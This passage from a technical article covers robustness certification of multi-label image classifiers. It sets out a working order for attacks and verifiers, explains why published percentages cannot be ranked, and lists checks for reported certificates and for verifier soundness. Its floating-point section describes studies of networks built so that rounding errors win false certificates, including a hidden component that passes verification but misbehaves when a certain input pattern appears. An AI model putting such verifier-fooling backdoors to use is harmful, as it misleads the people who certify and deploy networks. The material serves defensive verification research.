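MuLLoC and MultiGuard both certify sets of labels, but their running times differ enormously. *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers* reports an average time of 23.22 minutes for MuLLoC. At that rate, testing 500 images one after another would take about 194 hours, or eight days. MultiGuard needs 500,000 noisy forward passes for 500 images, which would take about nine minutes at the ImageNet speed that Cohen and colleagues measured. These times can't be used to rank the methods because the networks and guarantees differ.

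### A working order

The first step, before running anything, is to decide which claim about the labels matters, at what radius, and in which norm. The following order then avoids most of the compute-intensive steps.

1. Attack the classifier. If the attack changes a label within the required radius, that label needs no further work. Otherwise, any larger perturbation that works still gives an upper bound on the label's distance to failure. Skip this step if a certificate costs less than an attack, as it does for a Lipschitz-constrained network, or if the verifier begins with an attack of its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, point out that verifiers often do.
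2. Run linear bounds on all the labels in one batch, run intervals as well, and keep the better result for each label. Skip this step if the software can't handle some of the network's layers, or if a trial on a few images gives radii too small to be useful.
3. Tighten the bounds only for undecided labels, by optimising the slopes and then using a complete verifier. Skip any label that can't affect the claim. Once an attack has changed one label, for example, the whole-set claim is false whatever happens to the others.
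4. If the network is too large for these methods, use smoothing. Skip it if the system can't afford many forward passes per prediction, has to keep the original network's predictions, or needs protection against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of a useful size.

Tightening the certificate can improve it by at most the gap between the certificate and the attack. For label B, the attack succeeds at 0.27 and the certificate is 0.223, so tightening can add less than 0.05.

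Suppose the operator of the three-label network needs to know which labels are safe at a radius of 1.2. The attack shows that B is unsafe. The simplex certificate covers A and C only up to 1.000, but CROWN certifies both at 1.2. At a radius of 4, attacks show that A and B are unsafe and interval bounds certify C, so the operator doesn't need an exact query at either radius.

For labels that need a complete verifier, dividing the time between two tools can help. König gave each tool an hour per query on 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries for ReLU networks. Neurify decided 915 and VeriNet 841, but running each for half an hour per query would have decided 963. On MNIST, the gain was much smaller, from 1,799 for VeriNet alone to 1,817 for VeriNet combined with nnenum.

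The first thing to check is whether the tool can read the network. Each of the five tools that König ran on CPUs failed on at least 1,400 of those CIFAR-10 queries for reasons other than running out of time or memory, often because it didn't support the network's structure.

Hardware prices can also affect which method to choose. At the cloud prices König used, a machine with a graphics processor cost 46.9 times as much per hour as an ordinary one, so König gave the tools that use graphics processors correspondingly shorter time limits. Those tools were still the most economical in many cases. On the MNIST networks, however, Marabou, which runs on an ordinary processor, decided the most queries that no other tool could decide on the same budget.

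### Why published percentages can't be ranked

For multi-label image classifiers, MultiGuard has a certified recall of 66.4% on VOC 2007, PatchDEMUX has a certified average precision of 56.0% on PASCAL VOC, and MuLLoC's report includes a figure of 96.84%.

The 66.4% is for the top three labels of a smoothed classifier under $\ell_2$ perturbations of size up to 0.5. The 56.0% summarises precision over many thresholds when an attacker may place one patch on the image. The 96.84% is the share of labels that MuLLoC's fast queries settled as either robust or not robust, so it does not measure robustness.

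Single-label research has a similar problem. König finds that researchers have no agreed way of evaluating verifiers. They often create a benchmark to test their own method, and often don't explain clearly how they chose the methods they compare it with. As a result, researchers describe several methods as the state of the art although no one has compared them directly.

Results reported on the same dataset may not be fairly comparable, because they may come from different images. Jia and colleagues used a version of NUS-WIDE with 220,000 images, noting that the original had 269,648 but that some of the images' web addresses no longer work. They took their MS-COCO images from the validation set because the test images have no published labels.

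A shared multi-label benchmark would have to fix the network's weights, the thresholds or $k$, the images, the norm, the radius and the time limit. VNN-COMP's query format can already express claims about label sets. Smoothing would need a separate category because it certifies a different classifier. Someone choosing a method will learn more from testing each candidate on the same 100 images from the intended application than from published percentages.

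### What to check in a reported certificate

**Units.** An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes 127.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Many systems subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.225 and the verifier measures perturbations after this step, a radius of 0.5 is about 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale.

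Resizing also affects the certified radius. If a program shrinks a photograph by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, the $\ell_2$ size of any perturbation falls by at least half, so a radius of 0.5 for the small image covers perturbations of up to 1.0 in the original.

Researchers should choose the thresholds on separate data before certifying anything. In the three-label network, raising B's threshold from 0 to 1 increases its certified radius from 0.223 to 0.670 without changing the weights. The higher threshold would also make the classifier miss more images that contain B.

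Reporting precision at a fixed recall can hide a change of threshold. The threshold that gives 50% recall on clean images generally differs from the one that gives 50% certified recall, so a classifier deployed with a single threshold may not achieve both reported precisions.

A report should give separate figures for present and absent labels. If a photograph has three present labels out of 80, a verifier that certifies all 77 absent labels and none of the present ones has certified 96% of the labels, but an attack might still remove everything the network detected.

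The average certification rate depends on whether it is taken over labels or over their appearances in images. Suppose "person" appears in 500 images and has a certificate in 60% of them, while "toaster" appears in five and never has one. The average of the two labels' rates is 30%, but 59% of all appearances have a certificate.

MultiGuard's certified recall of 66.4% is an average over images. Jia and colleagues report an average of 2.5 objects per VOC 2007 image. If every object in an image had a different label, the average of 0.94 guaranteed labels per image would be only 38% of the collection's true labels. The real share is probably higher, because two dogs in one photograph are two objects but one label.

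Benchmarks often leave out images that the network misclassifies, as König reports for the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP. If a network classifies 70% of images correctly and a verifier certifies 60% of those, only 42% of all images are both correct and certified. Small samples also add uncertainty. A certified share near 50% measured on 500 random images has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

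**Timeouts.** Suppose a verifier proves 80 of 100 labels robust, refutes five and runs out of time on the other 15. The certified share is 80%, but leaving out the timeouts would raise it to 94%.

Timeouts also affect average running times. König counts every unsolved query as a full hour. One tool, BaBSB, averaged 3,241 seconds on the MNIST networks, and about 2,930 of those seconds came from unsolved queries. A longer time limit could therefore have raised its average even if it solved more queries.

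A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the report should give that classifier's accuracy on clean images, and that classifier should be the one deployed. The report should also state the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level and how often the classifier abstains.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers usually use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. In the standard 64-bit format, evaluating from left to right gives 0, while subtracting the two large numbers first gives 2,020.

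Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate certificates. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. For several standard ways of computing a convolution, they found adversarial examples within the certified radius of images that MIPVerify had certified.

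In these cases, the smallest possible margin was barely above zero, so a tiny rounding error could change the prediction. Different implementations of the same convolution round differently, so Jia and Rinard searched for such images separately for each implementation. They also built networks for which CROWN's software gave wrong results.

A radius found by bisection is especially vulnerable to rounding errors because the search stops where the smallest margin is close to zero. For label B, the smallest margin is about 0.000015 at a radius of 0.2236 and about 0.0014 at a radius of 0.223, roughly 90 times as large. Reporting a slightly smaller radius therefore helps protect against accidental errors with little loss in the certified radius.

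A small reduction in the radius does not protect against a network built to get a false certificate. Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which a rounding error changes the answer over a large part of the input range, not just near a decision boundary. MIPVerify wrongly declared their basic design robust in every test, with each of three solvers. They also showed that such a component can be hidden inside a useful network, which then passes verification but behaves differently when the input contains a certain pattern. This risk matters most when an outside party submits a network for certification.

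Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible. Jia and Rinard likewise argue that ad hoc fixes are not enough. They recommend that a verifier bound the rounding errors in both its own calculations and the deployed network's. Some verifiers already do this for simple sums of products, but it is unclear how well the approach works for faster convolution algorithms. The alternative is a quantized network, which stores and processes numbers at low precision in a way that avoids floating-point errors.

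### Testing the verifier

Programming errors are a separate risk, and ordinary benchmarks can miss them because no one knows the right answer to the hardest queries. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set of vision transformer problems, and no other tool found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

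Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, the benchmark that VNN-COMP uses, to provide queries with known answers. They trained 26 networks with a total of 206 hidden counterexamples, using a loss with two parts. One part makes the network misclassify each chosen point, only by a small margin. The other trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else, so that an attack is unlikely to find the chosen point. The benchmark exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

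Users can also run simpler tests. Singla and Feizi compared their certificates with attacks, partly to check that no certified radius exceeded the size of a successful perturbation. Any such case would reveal an error. The three-label network provides another test. Its true distances are known, so a verifier that certifies B at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.23 has a bug.

### Proofs that another program can check

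Testing a verifier can reveal bugs but can't rule them out. Proving the verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because a mature verifier is a large and complex program. The verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, examines. Users then have to trust only the checker.

For linear constraints, such a proof can be very short. Suppose each input of the three-label network may change by up to 0.1. Then $x_1 \ge 1.9$ and $x_2 \le 1.1$, and both hidden units stay on. If B could appear in the output, some permitted input would satisfy $-x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5 \ge 0$. But

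$$(-x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5) + (x_1 - 1.9) + 2\,(1.1 - x_2) = -0.2.$$

At such an input, all three terms on the left would be zero or more, so their sum could not be −0.2, and therefore B cannot appear. The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, and the checker only has to do the addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities like these has no solution.

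If some neurons are unstable, the proof is a branch-and-bound tree, and each final branch has its own list of multipliers. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that each list leads to a contradiction. Marabou produces such proofs.

The checker can have errors too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it has the same rounding problem as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point errors. Its developers also gave a computer-assisted proof that the core of the checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly. The trade-off is that the new checker scales less well than the original.

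So far, this approach covers only some verifiers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls for certified checkers for more of them, and warns that newer tools with probabilistic guarantees also lack proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so if the deployed network rounds its calculations, the certificate also needs a bound on the rounding errors.
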